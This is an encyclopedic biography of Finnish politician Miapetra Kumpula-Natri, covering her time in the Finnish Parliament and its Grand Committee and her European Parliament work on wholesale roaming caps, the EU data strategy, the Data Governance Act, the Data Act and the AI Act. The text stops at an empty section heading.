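# Miapetra Kumpula-Natri: her career and her work on European data and AI law

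## Education, the Finnish Parliament and election to the European Parliament

Miapetra Kumpula-Natri (born 19 May 1972 in Vaasa) is a Finnish engineer and politician of the Social Democratic Party (SDP). She sat in the Finnish Parliament from 2003 to 2014 and in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2024. She then returned to the Finnish Parliament, and in June 2026 asked to leave it for a post at an industry association. According to Les Rencontres Économiques' *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri*, a 2024 conference biography, she led the European Parliament's work on mobile roaming prices and on the EU's data strategy. She negotiated two laws for the centre-left Socialists and Democrats group: the Data Governance Act, which covers re-using protected public data and sharing data voluntarily, and the Data Act, which covers who may use the data that connected products generate. She was also a vice-chair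 of the European Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence.

### Vaasa, Lipponen and the 2003 election

Kumpula-Natri is an engineer by training. MyData's *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri*, a speaker page from a network that campaigns for people's control over their personal data, lists a bachelor's degree. She has also studied economics. Her official member page, the Parliament of Finland's *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri*, lists her as "engineer, student of Economics", and the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* lists economics among her studies. Neither mentions a degree in it. The Forum's profile also lists Finnish, Swedish, English, French and Russian as her languages.

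She entered national politics as a staff member. In an interview for Demokraatti's *Kiusallisia ekstrapäiviä* (2026), she said her work in Parliament began in 2000, when she became a special adviser to Paavo Lipponen, the Social Democratic Prime Minister. Special advisers in Finland are political appointees who normally leave when their minister does. Lipponen left office in the spring of 2003, so she held the job for at most about three years before winning her own seat.

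By then she was probably already a local politician. Les Rencontres Économiques credits her with more than 20 years on Vaasa's municipal council, while the European Internet Forum and *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri*, a profile from Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, give 20. The figures differ mostly because the two lower ones come from profiles dating from her first term in Brussels. Those profiles imply that she joined the council in the second half of the 1990s, in her mid-twenties. Sitra also reports that she chaired the assembly of the Ostrobothnia Regional Council, the joint body of the municipalities around Vaasa.

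She was elected to Parliament in March 2003, then named Miapetra Kumpula. Statistics Finland's *Numbers of votes for the elected candidates and comparative figures by constituency* (2004) lists her official total as 6,245 votes in the Vaasa constituency. She placed second among the three Social Democrats elected there, between Harry Wallin (6,941) and Jutta Urpilainen (5,365), who later led the party.

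A Finnish voter picks one candidate, and the vote also counts towards the total of that candidate's party. The party's most popular candidate in a constituency gets a comparison figure equal to the party's total there, the second gets half of it, the third a third, and so on. The seats go to the candidates with the highest figures across all parties. The Social Democrats won 39,039 votes in Vaasa. About one in six of those votes went to Kumpula, who placed second among the party's candidates and so had a figure of 19,519.5. This was well above the 11,940.857 with which the seventh Centre Party candidate won a seat.

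Her membership began on 19 March 2003, and she kept her seat at the elections of 2007 and 2011.

### The Grand Committee

During these eleven years, Kumpula-Natri chaired the Grand Committee, which decides the Finnish Parliament's position on EU proposals. Her later biographies from Les Rencontres Économiques, the European Internet Forum and Sitra all single out this post, but none gives the years she held it.

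When Finland joined the EU, much of Parliament's power to make law moved to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states sit. Without a check, a minister could have agreed in Brussels to a law that Parliament would previously have had to pass. So Parliament kept the right to define Finland's stance on anything it would once have decided itself, and gave that right to the Grand Committee instead of the full chamber. The Grand Committee has 25 members and 13 deputies, several of whom also chair party groups or other committees (Parliament of Finland, 2019). Other committees prepare decisions for the chamber, but the Grand Committee takes the decision itself on most EU business. Foreign and security policy goes to the Foreign Affairs Committee.

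A proposal for an EU law goes through it like this:

1. The government sends the proposal to Parliament. The Constitution obliges it to do so whenever the subject falls within Parliament's remit.
2. The Speaker passes the file to the Grand Committee and decides which of the 16 specialist committees must advise on it. The Grand Committee can ask others as well.
3. The specialist committees write opinions, each on its own field.
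4. The Grand Committee states Parliament's position. It usually follows a specialist committee's advice but is free not to. Until it has decided, Finland cannot put forward a position in the EU.
5. Before the Council meets, the minister comes to the committee, which has already had a memo with the government's line on each item, and leaves with a mandate. The committee can add written instructions. A minister who departs from them has to explain why without delay.

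If the talks in Brussels move away from the mandate, the ministry sends a follow-up and the committee can revise the mandate. The Prime Minister appears at the committee before and after every EU summit. A second, looser procedure covers papers that are not yet legislation, such as the Commission's strategies and communications. The committee has an unlimited right to information on these papers, and its view is a guideline for the government.

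This binds ministers politically, because the government answers to Parliament for everything it does, but not legally. The committee mostly meets in private, although it publishes its minutes, and it can impose secrecy where openness would reveal Finland's room to negotiate. The guide calls Parliament's position strong compared with that of most other national parliaments. Parliament published the guide and has an interest in making that claim, but an academic study of Finland and the EU also found that the Grand Committee had a prominent role in scrutinising EU proposals (Lunardelli, 2014).

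The committee was less satisfied. In Kumpula-Natri's last winter in Helsinki, it was working on a long report about the government's EU policy, the Parliament of Finland's *Valtioneuvoston selonteko EU-politiikasta 2013* (2014). The committee was considering a government policy paper rather than a single draft law, but it followed much the same process on a larger scale. Parliament referred the paper on 19 June 2013. All the specialist committees could comment, and twelve did. A working subcommittee prepared the text. The committee heard nine Finnish members of the European Parliament, trade unions, employers, student groups and Lipponen. It also heard a director from Technology Industries of Finland, the association Kumpula-Natri would ask to join twelve years later. Delegations went to Brussels in November and Moscow in January, and the committee ran a public discussion online in the second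 half of January. The EU's planned banking union was also a central subject that year, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Parliament Finland Yearbook 2013*.

The biographies do not give the dates of her chairmanship, so it is safer to treat the report as the committee's work than as hers. It is still useful for understanding the background she brought to the European Parliament, because it discusses digital policy in terms that recur in later European debates. The committee called progress towards a European digital single market painfully slow and warned that the global digital economy would keep developing while Europe made its rules. It wanted data protection rules that worked in practice without burdening companies with paperwork, and a copyright system that suited digital business. It also thought Finland should aim to become a worldwide hub for data traffic.

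The report also described weaknesses in the system. Finland's procedure was designed mainly to form positions after the Commission had published a proposal, although the best time to influence the Commission is earlier. The specialist committees had no full list of the EU business they would receive in a given year, and Parliament's officials still lacked full access to the government's database of EU files. The government had reported that between 2008 and 2012 Finland voted against a legislative proposal in the Council once and abstained five times. The committee had no breakdown of those six votes and could not tell how well they matched Parliament's positions. This was a serious gap in accountability, because the committee's job is to give ministers their mandates. The committee accepted that a country with 7 of the Council's 352 votes usually does best inside the majority, but it thought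 Finland could stay outside the majority more often without losing goodwill if it gave its partners good reasons early enough.

Minutes from the Parliament of Finland show how a committee chair can shape Parliament's position. They cover a 2015 meeting, held after Kumpula-Natri had left Parliament, on Greece's request for a new loan programme from the euro area's rescue fund. The chair, Anne-Mari Virolainen, put forward a base proposal that the committee agree with the government's line. After a sixteen-minute break, a member named Karimäki, seconded by Biaudet, moved a different text, which would have made the stability, unity and future of the euro area the aim of Finland's negotiators. Writing the base proposal gives the chair a real advantage because other members have to argue against it. But any member who finds a seconder can challenge the proposal, and when it simply backs the government,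 the chair adds little of their own.

### The 2014 European election

In May 2014 Kumpula-Natri won one of the SDP's two seats in the European Parliament, out of Finland's 13. Her aims as a new member were employment, help for children and families under strain, better welfare services, affordable energy, and stable long-term rules for climate and energy policy, according to the Women Economic Forum's profile *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri*. The profile's rough English suggests that it was translated from her own Finnish. The aims are fairly standard for a Social Democrat, with an engineer's interest in energy added, and do not include data or AI.

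She gave up her seat in the Finnish Parliament on 1 July 2014, and Harry Wallin, who had finished ahead of her in 2003, replaced her for the rest of the term. The Parliament's official page lists her first period of membership as running to the end of that term on 21 April 2015, twelve years in all, and notes separately that she left early for the European Parliament. Her later biographies give eleven years because they count only the time she served.

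### How the European Parliament works

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council decide on them together. The Grand Committee takes part through the Council, by telling a Finnish minister what to argue for there, while a member of the European Parliament can change the text directly. Governments do not instruct members, and Finnish members have no official standing in the Parliament in Helsinki, although the Grand Committee meets them regularly.

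Members of the European Parliament sit in political groups rather than by country. Kumpula-Natri's party belongs to the Socialists and Democrats group, the second largest after the 2014 election. The groups share out seats on the committees, where most of the detailed work happens. Members can join a committee as full members or substitutes. Substitutes may speak, propose amendments, take charge of files, and vote when a full member of their group is away.

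One committee takes charge of each Commission proposal and appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position as a set of amendments and leads the negotiations. The political groups compete for these posts, and the larger ones get more of them. Other members file their own amendments, often hundreds. Each of the other groups names a shadow rapporteur to follow the file and negotiate on its behalf. The rapporteur and the shadows then work out compromises that can win a majority, and the committee votes.

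Parliament then negotiates with the Council, usually in three-way meetings called trilogues. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, and the shadow rapporteurs also attend. The country holding the Council's six-month presidency represents the member states. The Commission, which wrote the proposal, attends to help the two sides reach a deal. Any deal is provisional until both the full Parliament and the Council approve it.

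This makes credit hard to assign. A rapporteur controls the draft and the agenda but has to make concessions to win a majority, and then more concessions to the Council. A shadow rapporteur can win a good deal if the rapporteur needs the votes of the shadow's group, but one from a small group may get little. Kumpula-Natri was rapporteur on roaming and a shadow rapporteur, for one of the two big groups, on the Data Governance Act and the Data Act.

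Committee opinions and own-initiative reports carry less legal weight. A committee that is not in charge of a file can adopt an opinion advising the lead committee, usually by proposing amendments, which the lead committee may vote down. Parliament can also write an own-initiative report on a subject it chooses or in response to a Commission strategy. Such a report has a rapporteur, shadow rapporteurs and amendments like any other, but it ends in a non-binding resolution. Parliament uses it to tell the Commission, before the legal drafting is finished, what it will want to see. Kumpula-Natri's report on the European data strategy was an own-initiative report.

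## Committee seats and the laws on roaming and data, 2014–2024

Kumpula-Natri sat on the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) throughout her ten years in the European Parliament. ITRE covers telecoms, energy, research and much of digital policy. It was the lead committee on wholesale roaming, the data strategy, the Data Governance Act and the Data Act, so she did most of her legislative work there.

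Her other posts mattered less for these laws. She was a substitute on the committees for employment, constitutional affairs and international trade (INTA), and became a full member of INTA in October 2023, nine months before her last term ended. The European Parliament's leaflet *Finländska ledamöter* (November 2023) lists her on both ITRE and INTA. From February 2020 she was also a vice-chair of the delegation for relations with the United States. Delegations meet foreign legislators and have no formal part in making EU law. She also sat on the special committee on artificial intelligence from 2020 to 2022.

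Finnish voters re-elected her in May 2019. The SDP again won two seats, and the other went to Eero Heinäluoma. She worked on roaming in her first term and on data in her second.

### Wholesale roaming, 2016–2017

In 2015 the EU decided to abolish roaming surcharges from 15 June 2017, so that customers travelling in the EU would pay what they paid at home. The decision left out the wholesale market, in which operators pay each other, because the Commission still had to study it. The Commission's review found that national wholesale markets were working badly, according to *Wholesale roaming regulation*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Negreiro, 2017). In June 2016 the Commission proposed new caps on wholesale prices, and Kumpula-Natri became rapporteur for the proposal.

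A cap was needed because of how operators bill each other. Agence Europe's *End to roaming costs* gives the example of a Belgian customer using a phone in Spain, where the Spanish operator charges the Belgian operator for using its network. As long as roaming surcharges were legal, the Belgian operator could pass the charge on to the customer. Without them, every gigabyte used in Spain would cost the Belgian operator money and bring in no extra revenue. Kumpula-Natri described the result as a choice between two evils in *S&Ds push for an ambitious wholesale cap reduction to abolish roaming charges*, a press release from her political group, the S&D Group. Operators would either raise domestic prices for all their customers or ask their national regulator for permission to keep charging for roaming. In *EU governments put promise to end roaming fees at risk*, the consumer organisation BEUC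 also feared that some operators would restrict how much customers could use their phones abroad.

The main dispute was over the price cap on data. The Commission proposed €8.50 per gigabyte, which Agence Europe described as an 83% cut, implying an existing cap of about €50. In her draft report of September 2016, Kumpula-Natri proposed €5 per gigabyte, falling each year to €1 by July 2021. She reasoned that an operator's cost per gigabyte drops as people use more data, so customers should benefit.

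ITRE went further than its own rapporteur, voting 53 to 5, with 2 abstentions, for a cap starting at €4 and falling to €1 in 2020. Kumpula-Natri defended the lower figures mainly on competition grounds. She argued that high caps would hurt small operators and those with generous data plans, which often had the best offers.

In December 2016 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled on a wholesale roaming cap of €10 per gigabyte, falling to €5 in mid-2021, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Wholesale roaming* (2016). The cap would start above the Commission's proposal and later drop below it. The Council also wanted to let an operator that could not recover its costs ask its regulator for permission to charge more than the cap.

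Tourism explains much of the Council's position. Malta, Cyprus, Spain, Croatia and Portugal wanted high caps because they receive many visitors, and their operators earn money when those visitors use local networks. Finland wanted low caps because its customers use a lot of data and its operators would have to pay for that use abroad. Kumpula-Natri's position was therefore good for both small operators and Finland. Agence Europe placed the United Kingdom with Finland, but Capacity Media's *EU ministers back higher wholesale data caps* counted it among the countries that blocked lower caps.

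Operators were divided too. ETNO, which represents large network owners, had warned during the Commission's earlier consultation that foreign operators could use cheap roaming access to sell plans in a country's domestic market. It also worried about congested networks and weaker incentives to invest. Virtual operators, which rent network capacity to sell mobile plans, wanted lower wholesale caps. They had less bargaining power and, by their own account, paid the full regulated price for wholesale access.

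Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 31 January 2017, after a third round of talks. The deal capped wholesale charges at 3.2 cents a minute for calls and 1 cent per text. The left-hand columns below show the data caps listed in the European Parliament's *Wholesale roaming markets* (2017). The last column applies those caps to a €30-a-month plan with unlimited data at home.

| From | Wholesale cap per gigabyte | Surcharge-free roaming data on a €30 unlimited plan |
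|---|---:|---:|
| 15 June 2017 | €7.70 | 7.8 GB |
| 1 January 2018 | €6.00 | 10 GB |
| 1 January 2019 | €4.50 | 13.3 GB |
| 1 January 2020 | €3.50 | 17.1 GB |
| 1 January 2021 | €3.00 | 20 GB |
| 1 January 2022 to 30 June 2022 | €2.50 | 24 GB |

The allowance comes from separate "fair use" rules, which Agence Europe's *Inter-institutional agreement on wholesale roaming* explained with the same €30 plan. The operator doubles the monthly price and divides the result by the wholesale cap. In 2018 the cap was €6 per gigabyte, so the allowance was €60 divided by €6, or 10 gigabytes. A lower cap therefore gave travellers more data.

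An operator could still lose money on a heavy user. At the full cap, those 10 gigabytes would cost it €60, twice what the customer had paid for the month. But an EU official told Agence Europe that actual wholesale prices were generally 40 to 70% below the caps, which would put the bill between €18 and €36. The official conceded that an operator might lose money in a given month but expected the costs to even out overall.

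Whether the agreed cap was closer to Parliament's position or the Council's depends on the year. The opening cap of €7.70 was closer to the Council's €10 than to Parliament's €4. By mid-2021 the cap was €3, halfway between the two sides, and the final €2.50 was closer to Parliament's figure. *S&Ds secure roaming deal*, from her S&D Group, gives a five-year average of €4.40, roughly half the Commission's flat €8.50. That average is about right, but the comparison flatters the deal because both Parliament and the Council had wanted caps that fell over time.

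Parliament also removed the Council's surcharge clause, to Greece's regret. The large operators did get some protection, because a host network could end its wholesale agreement with a foreign operator if a significant share of that operator's customers were roaming permanently. The host network's national regulator had to authorise this first.

The full Parliament approved the deal on 6 April 2017 by 549 votes to 27, with 50 abstentions. Critics in the debate the day before, recorded in the European Parliament's *Roamingvorleistungsmärkte* (2017), were mostly worried about people who never travelled. João Ferreira, a Portuguese member of the Left group, feared that customers in southern countries would pay for tourists' traffic through higher domestic bills, and he criticised both the Commission and Kumpula-Natri for not considering better protection. David Borrelli of the Eurosceptic EFDD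 group credited an amendment from his own group with halving Parliament's caps and blamed the Council for then doubling them.

The stronger criticism is that the caps were too high to matter much. Paul Rübig, the Austrian member who shadowed the file for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), said in the same debate that the average price in the EU was already €2.77 per gigabyte. On that figure, the cap would not drop below the 2017 average until 2022. Rübig thought this was fine because the aim was to stop abuse rather than set prices, but MVNO Europe, the virtual operators' association, disagreed. In EUbusiness' *Agreement on roaming wholesale caps detrimental to competition and end-users* (2017), it called the caps "much too high" and pointed to retail offers of €1 or €2 per gigabyte, although it praised the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs for fighting for lower caps. Less than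 two years after the deal, Agence Europe's *End of roaming, mobile virtual network operators heavily penalised in wholesale market* reported a later study that came to the same conclusion.

The law met its main aim by ending surcharges on time, but it helped small operators less than Kumpula-Natri had wanted. The EU renewed the rules in 2022 with lower caps, which fall to €1 per gigabyte in 2027, about six years later than her draft proposed.

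### The European data strategy, 2020–2021

In February 2020 the Commission published a strategy for a single European market in data. Parliament responded with a non-binding own-initiative report, and Kumpula-Natri was again the rapporteur. According to EU Reporter, ITRE expected the Commission to take the report into account in the Data Act, then due in the second half of 2021.

She argued that data was not flowing across Europe because of a lack of "understanding, trust and interoperability", a phrase from the report quoted in Agence Europe's *European Parliament supports “European Schengen for Data Economy*. Interoperability, the only technical one of the three, means that different systems can exchange data and use what they receive. Understanding and trust concern whether a company knows what its data is worth and believes that sharing it is safe.

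She also said in the S&D Group's *We have a Data Strategy that works for the people, say S&Ds* that only the largest technology companies could take full advantage of data and AI, even though European industry was producing more and more data. In her Parliament Magazine article *Building a European data strategy*, she wrote that Europe needed better digital skills, faster networks with more capacity, and enough trust for small companies and public bodies to share data. She cited a Commission estimate that the EU's data economy would grow from 2% to 6% of GDP in seven years and reach €829 billion by 2025.

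The European Parliament's *European strategy for data* summarised the resolution as a call for legislation that put people first and rested on privacy and transparency, so that Europeans and companies based in the EU could benefit from industrial and public data. Parliament wanted a Data Act that would make data flow more fairly between companies, and between companies and public bodies. It also wanted the growing data sector to cut its carbon footprint and electronic waste. Her group also stressed workers' rights.

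Parliament adopted the resolution on 25 March 2021 by a large majority. The minutes in the European Parliament's *Second voting session* (2021) record a single vote on the whole text, which suggests the groups had settled their main differences in committee.

Two of the resolution's main requests became law. The Data Governance Act, adopted in 2022, deals with trust in data sharing, and the Data Act, adopted in 2023, deals with fair access. The Commission had already announced both in its own strategy, and it had proposed the Data Governance Act four months before Parliament voted on the resolution. The resolution is therefore stronger evidence of what Parliament would support, and of Kumpula-Natri's ability to win a large majority for it, than of her influence on the Commission's plans. Neither law covers her points about skills and networks, which mostly depended on budgets and national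 governments.

### Shadow rapporteur on two data laws

As shadow rapporteur, Kumpula-Natri negotiated the Data Governance Act with Angelika Niebler of Germany and the Data Act with Pilar del Castillo of Spain, both rapporteurs from the EPP.

Parltrack, a database built from Parliament's public records, links Kumpula-Natri to about 110 items on the Data Governance Act and 221 on the Data Act. These counts show that she was active on both files, but they do not measure her influence. Members sign most amendments jointly, and a joint amendment counts for everyone who signed it. An amendment may rewrite an article or change a single word, and many never come to a vote because the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs fold them into compromise texts.

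A better test is to follow particular provisions from the first draft to the final law. For the Data Governance Act, this works reasonably well for tracing Parliament's position, but not for identifying any one group's contribution.

### The Data Governance Act

The Act has three main parts, and none of them forces anyone to share data.

The first covers data, such as health records, that public bodies hold but cannot simply publish because it contains personal information, trade secrets or someone else's intellectual property. A public body that lets researchers or companies re-use such data has to protect it, for instance by making it anonymous or allowing access only inside a secure computer system.

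The Act also regulates data intermediaries, companies that connect those who have data with those who want it. An intermediary must notify a national authority and stay neutral, and it cannot use the data it handles for its own purposes. These rules are meant to build trust, since a company may be more willing to share data through an intermediary that has no interest in exploiting it.

Finally, the Act covers data altruism, in which people and companies donate data for purposes such as medical research. Non-profit organisations that collect these donations can join a public register if they meet set standards.

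ITRE adopted its position in July 2021. Kumpula-Natri warned against putting at risk the rights that Europeans had recently won, according to Agence Europe's *European data governance takes another step forward in European Parliament*. Her group's main message, in the S&D Group's *S&Ds on Data Governance Act* (2021), was that the law had to prevent monopolistic practices. Two of the committee's changes had different fates:

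- **Exclusive deals.** A public body might give one company the sole right to re-use its data. The Commission proposed to allow this only in limited cases and for no more than three years. The committee wanted a limit of 12 months, and the final law has 12 months.
- **Data sent outside the EU.** The committee wanted the Commission to use delegated acts, which Parliament can veto, when deciding whether a foreign country protects sensitive public data well enough. In the final law the Commission makes that general decision through implementing acts, which Parliament cannot veto. Delegated acts remain only for extra conditions on highly sensitive data.

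The shorter limit on exclusive deals fits her group's statements about monopolies, but it was the whole committee's position, so the credit is not her group's alone. Parliament did not get all the control over foreign transfers that it had asked for.

### The Data Act and the dispute over trade secrets

The Data Act goes further by creating duties to share data. Its central rule concerns connected products, such as cars, fridges and factory machines, which constantly record data about how they work. Before the Act, the manufacturer usually controlled that data simply because it had designed the product.

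Under the Act, a farmer with a connected tractor can now get its data free of charge and can tell the manufacturer to send it to someone else, such as an independent repair shop. The manufacturer may ask the repair shop for reasonable compensation. The shop may use the data only for purposes agreed with the farmer, and may not use it to build a competing tractor. The farmer cannot use the Act to send the data to the very largest online platforms, which the EU classes as "gatekeepers". This exclusion is in line with Kumpula-Natri's 2021 argument that the biggest companies already benefited most from data.

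The Act also covers cloud services, which store and process data on rented computers. Customers often stay with a provider because leaving is slow and expensive. The Act requires providers to help them switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. Other chapters protect companies from unfair contract terms on data and let public bodies demand company data in exceptional situations, such as a natural disaster. Most of the Act has applied since September 2025.

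Manufacturers objected mainly to the duty to share data. In May 2023 Siemens, SAP and several other companies told the Commission in a letter that the law would force them to hand over know-how and design data to outside firms as well as their customers. Data from a machine can reveal how its maker built or tuned it. The companies asked for a right to refuse when sharing would endanger trade secrets, safety or cybersecurity.

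The preamble of the Act addresses this point. If a company could refuse to share data simply by calling it a trade secret, it could defeat the purpose of the law. The repair shop would still lack the data and could not check whether the claim was true.

The final text is a compromise. The manufacturer must first identify the trade secrets and agree on safeguards with the user, such as a confidentiality agreement. It can withhold the data if they cannot agree or if the user breaks the terms. It can refuse outright only in exceptional cases, when it can show, case by case, that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the safeguards. It must then give its reasons in writing and notify the national authority, and the user can challenge the refusal. The Commission's original proposal had no such right to refuse.

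### Proposed changes to both laws, 2025–2026

The Commission proposed changing both laws in its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, it would merge the Data Governance Act and two older laws, on public data and the free movement of non-personal data, into the Data Act, and exempt small businesses from some of the cloud-switching rules. It would also make the rules for data intermediaries voluntary, a significant retreat because the compulsory rules were meant to give companies a reason to trust these firms.

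The proposal would also give manufacturers more protection for their trade secrets, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explained. A company could refuse to share data if there was a high risk that its secrets would leak to countries with weaker protection. The farmer's repair shop would probably notice little difference, but a manufacturer worried about a foreign competitor would have a new ground for refusing.

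The governments spent most of 2026 on their response. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), a compromise text from April kept the Commission's general approach but adjusted the rules on cloud services and on public bodies' re-use of data. The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that protecting trade secrets was again among its aims. White noted the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the Council still had to negotiate with Parliament.

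None of these changes had become law by mid-November 2026. A separate omnibus on AI entered into force that July. It amended the AI Act but did not change the data-sharing rules that Kumpula-Natri had helped negotiate.

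## Artificial intelligence: the special committee, the AI Act and her public views

In September 2020, while she was working on Parliament's data strategy report, Kumpula-Natri took a senior post on a new committee for artificial intelligence. The two subjects overlap because developers train most AI systems on large amounts of data. She had less formal power over AI than over data, as she never led Parliament's work on an AI law and contributed to the AI Act mainly through an advisory opinion from ITRE.

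### The special committee, 2020–2022

Parliament created the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) in June 2020 to study AI's effects on the EU economy and propose a long-term plan. The European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* lists skills, jobs, health, transport, farming, defence, energy and online public services among the fields in AIDA's mandate. A special committee is temporary and cannot amend legislation, so AIDA's main product was a non-binding own-initiative report.

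The 33 members of the special committee, AIDA, first met on 23 September 2020. They elected Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, as chair, and Kumpula-Natri as the first of four vice-chairs. A vice-chair stands in for the chair and helps to run the committee, but has no special say over its report. Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, drafted the report as rapporteur. Kumpula-Natri was also not her group's lead voice on AI. IEU Monitoring (2022) named Brando Benifei of Italy as the Socialists and Democrats' negotiator on AI and Ibán García del Blanco of Spain as their spokesperson in AIDA.

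The committee was due to work for 12 months, but Parliament extended this to 18. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023), a study of what members said at two of the committee's hearings, reports that it held 30 hearings and ten workshops in that time. At one of those two hearings, on AI and the data strategy, Kumpula-Natri said on 30 September 2021 that "if AI algorithms are the engine, the data is the fuel", and added that the finest engine is useless without fuel.

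Chiappetta objected that this way of thinking risks reducing people to inputs and overlooks the harm careless data collection can do. A facial recognition database, for example, may contain too many people from communities the police already watch more closely. This criticism is fair to the metaphor but less fair to Kumpula-Natri's views as a whole. She had warned in 2020 that AI could pick up biases from real-life data, and in 2022 she proposed that developers check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

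### What she tried to change in the report

Members filed well over a thousand amendments to Voss's draft. The European Parliament's *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021), a Swedish-language list from 21 December, includes several that Kumpula-Natri signed with other members of her group.

Voss wanted the Commission to bring AI researchers and companies closer together, for instance through business networks and advice points at universities. Kumpula-Natri and four colleagues kept this proposal and added citizens' panels and a role for the public in setting research priorities.

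Another dealt with a proposed flagship European centre for AI research. Voss and many of his EPP colleagues wanted to concentrate resources in a single region, and their amendment explicitly ruled out a distributed network. Kumpula-Natri was the first signatory of an amendment in favour of such a network, built on existing and future regional centres. Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish member of the EPP, filed almost the same text. A network would probably have suited Finland, which was less likely than the largest member states to host a single centre.

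However, these signatures are weak evidence of anyone's settled view. Virkkunen also signed Voss's amendment for a single region, and Kumpula-Natri signed two different versions of the network proposal. The one she led kept Voss's figure of about €1 billion a year for ten years but removed a passage on testing schemes, while the other did the reverse.

### The final report

AIDA adopted its report in March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it on 3 May by 495 to 34, with 102 abstentions.

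According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*, members concluded that the EU had fallen behind in the global technology race and that others, often undemocratic governments, might set the standards for AI. They wanted the EU to set global standards itself and public debate to focus on AI's potential to complement people's work. They thought the EU should regulate particular uses according to their risk instead of always regulating the technology itself. The main dangers they named were mass surveillance, profiling by dominant online platforms and autonomous weapons.

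The report came too late to influence the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but it could still influence Parliament's response, mainly because Tudorache and Benifei worked on both. They jointly led Parliament's work on the Act, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The EPP Group, to which AIDA's rapporteur belonged, later claimed that the report included all its points on promoting innovation, which suggests that the group was happy with the result.

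### The AI Act and ITRE's opinion

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It would ban a few uses, such as manipulating people in ways likely to harm them. Most of its duties would apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that employers use to sift job applications. The company that develops such a system would have to check its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The employer (the "user" in the proposal) would have fewer duties.

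The internal market and civil liberties committees led Parliament's work on the AI Act. ITRE wrote an opinion as an "associated committee", a status that gives a committee more influence than usual over the parts of a law closest to its own field. For ITRE, those parts were mainly technical standards, cybersecurity, innovation and small firms.

Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the EPP, was ITRE's rapporteur, and Kumpula-Natri was the shadow rapporteur for the Socialists and Democrats. Maydell set much of the direction before other members filed amendments. In the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), dated 3 March, she proposed an internationally accepted definition of AI, realistic technical standards and more help for small firms. She also proposed an EU programme of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under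 official supervision before selling them.

Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2021/0106(COD)* links her to 113 amendments in ITRE, all dated 31 March 2022. The amendments have two competing aims.

Some of her proposals made the rules easier for developers to follow. The Commission wanted training data to be free of errors and complete, which is close to impossible for a large data set. Kumpula-Natri proposed that developers make their "best possible efforts" instead. They could also rely on outside suppliers' assurances about some aspects of the data's quality. The people overseeing a high-risk system would need to understand it "sufficiently", where the Commission had written "fully". Small and medium-sized firms would have priority access to sandboxes.

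Some of her other amendments would have added duties for users of AI systems and rights for the people affected. An employer that wanted to screen job applications with AI, for example, would first have had to assess the likely effects on applicants' rights, publish the results and register the use in an EU database. It would also have had to tell applicants about the system. A rejected applicant could have asked for an explanation, including the main factors in the decision and how much each counted. The applicant could also have complained to a national authority, which would have had six months to investigate, and claimed compensation from the employer for any damage.

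ITRE adopted its opinion on 14 June 2022 by 61 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *Eva Maydell's opinion report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022). Kumpula-Natri is not on the list of members present for the vote, but two sentences in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) closely match her amendments. The first is a call for AI systems that use less energy and fewer resources, and the second is a warning that a declared level of accuracy does not prove that a system will stay accurate. Neither was in the matching passages of Maydell's draft. Both are small additions to the preamble, and other members may have proposed the same words.

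The new definition of AI is harder to credit to her. She wanted to define AI as a "machine-based system" with varying levels of autonomy and to drop the Commission's list of techniques. But Maydell had already asked for an international definition, and Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that Beer, another shadow rapporteur, also proposed "machine-based system".

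The table follows some of Kumpula-Natri's proposals into the opinion and the final law.

| Her proposal, March 2022 | ITRE's opinion, June 2022 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Define AI as a machine-based system with varying autonomy | Included | Included in a longer definition |
| "Best possible efforts" on the quality of training data | Included | Included in similar words |
| Openness about why data was originally collected | Included | Kept for personal data |
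| A definition of AI literacy | Included | Broader definition, plus a duty to ensure that staff have enough AI literacy |
| Users register each high-risk use | Included | Only for public authorities |
| Users assess the effects on fundamental rights | Left out | Mainly for public bodies, providers of public services, and some banks and insurers |
| Right to an explanation and to complain | Left out | Included, without her six-month deadline |
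| Trade unions get information and documents on AI at work | Left out | Employers must inform workers and their representatives, but need not hand over the documents |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI | Left out | Included, with lighter rules for most open-source models |
| Right to compensation from the user | Left out | Left out |

ITRE accepted more of her technical proposals than of her proposals on rights, partly because rights were mainly the lead committees' responsibility. Four of the five proposals that ITRE left out still reached the Act in some form, usually narrower. This is not good evidence of her influence, because other members and campaign groups were asking for similar things and the lead committees wrote Parliament's position. She spoke in the plenary debate on 13 June 2023, the day before Parliament adopted that position.

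In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament had backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, so that guidance and standards would be ready. Parliament approved the final changes in June, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026).

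### Citizens, equality and education

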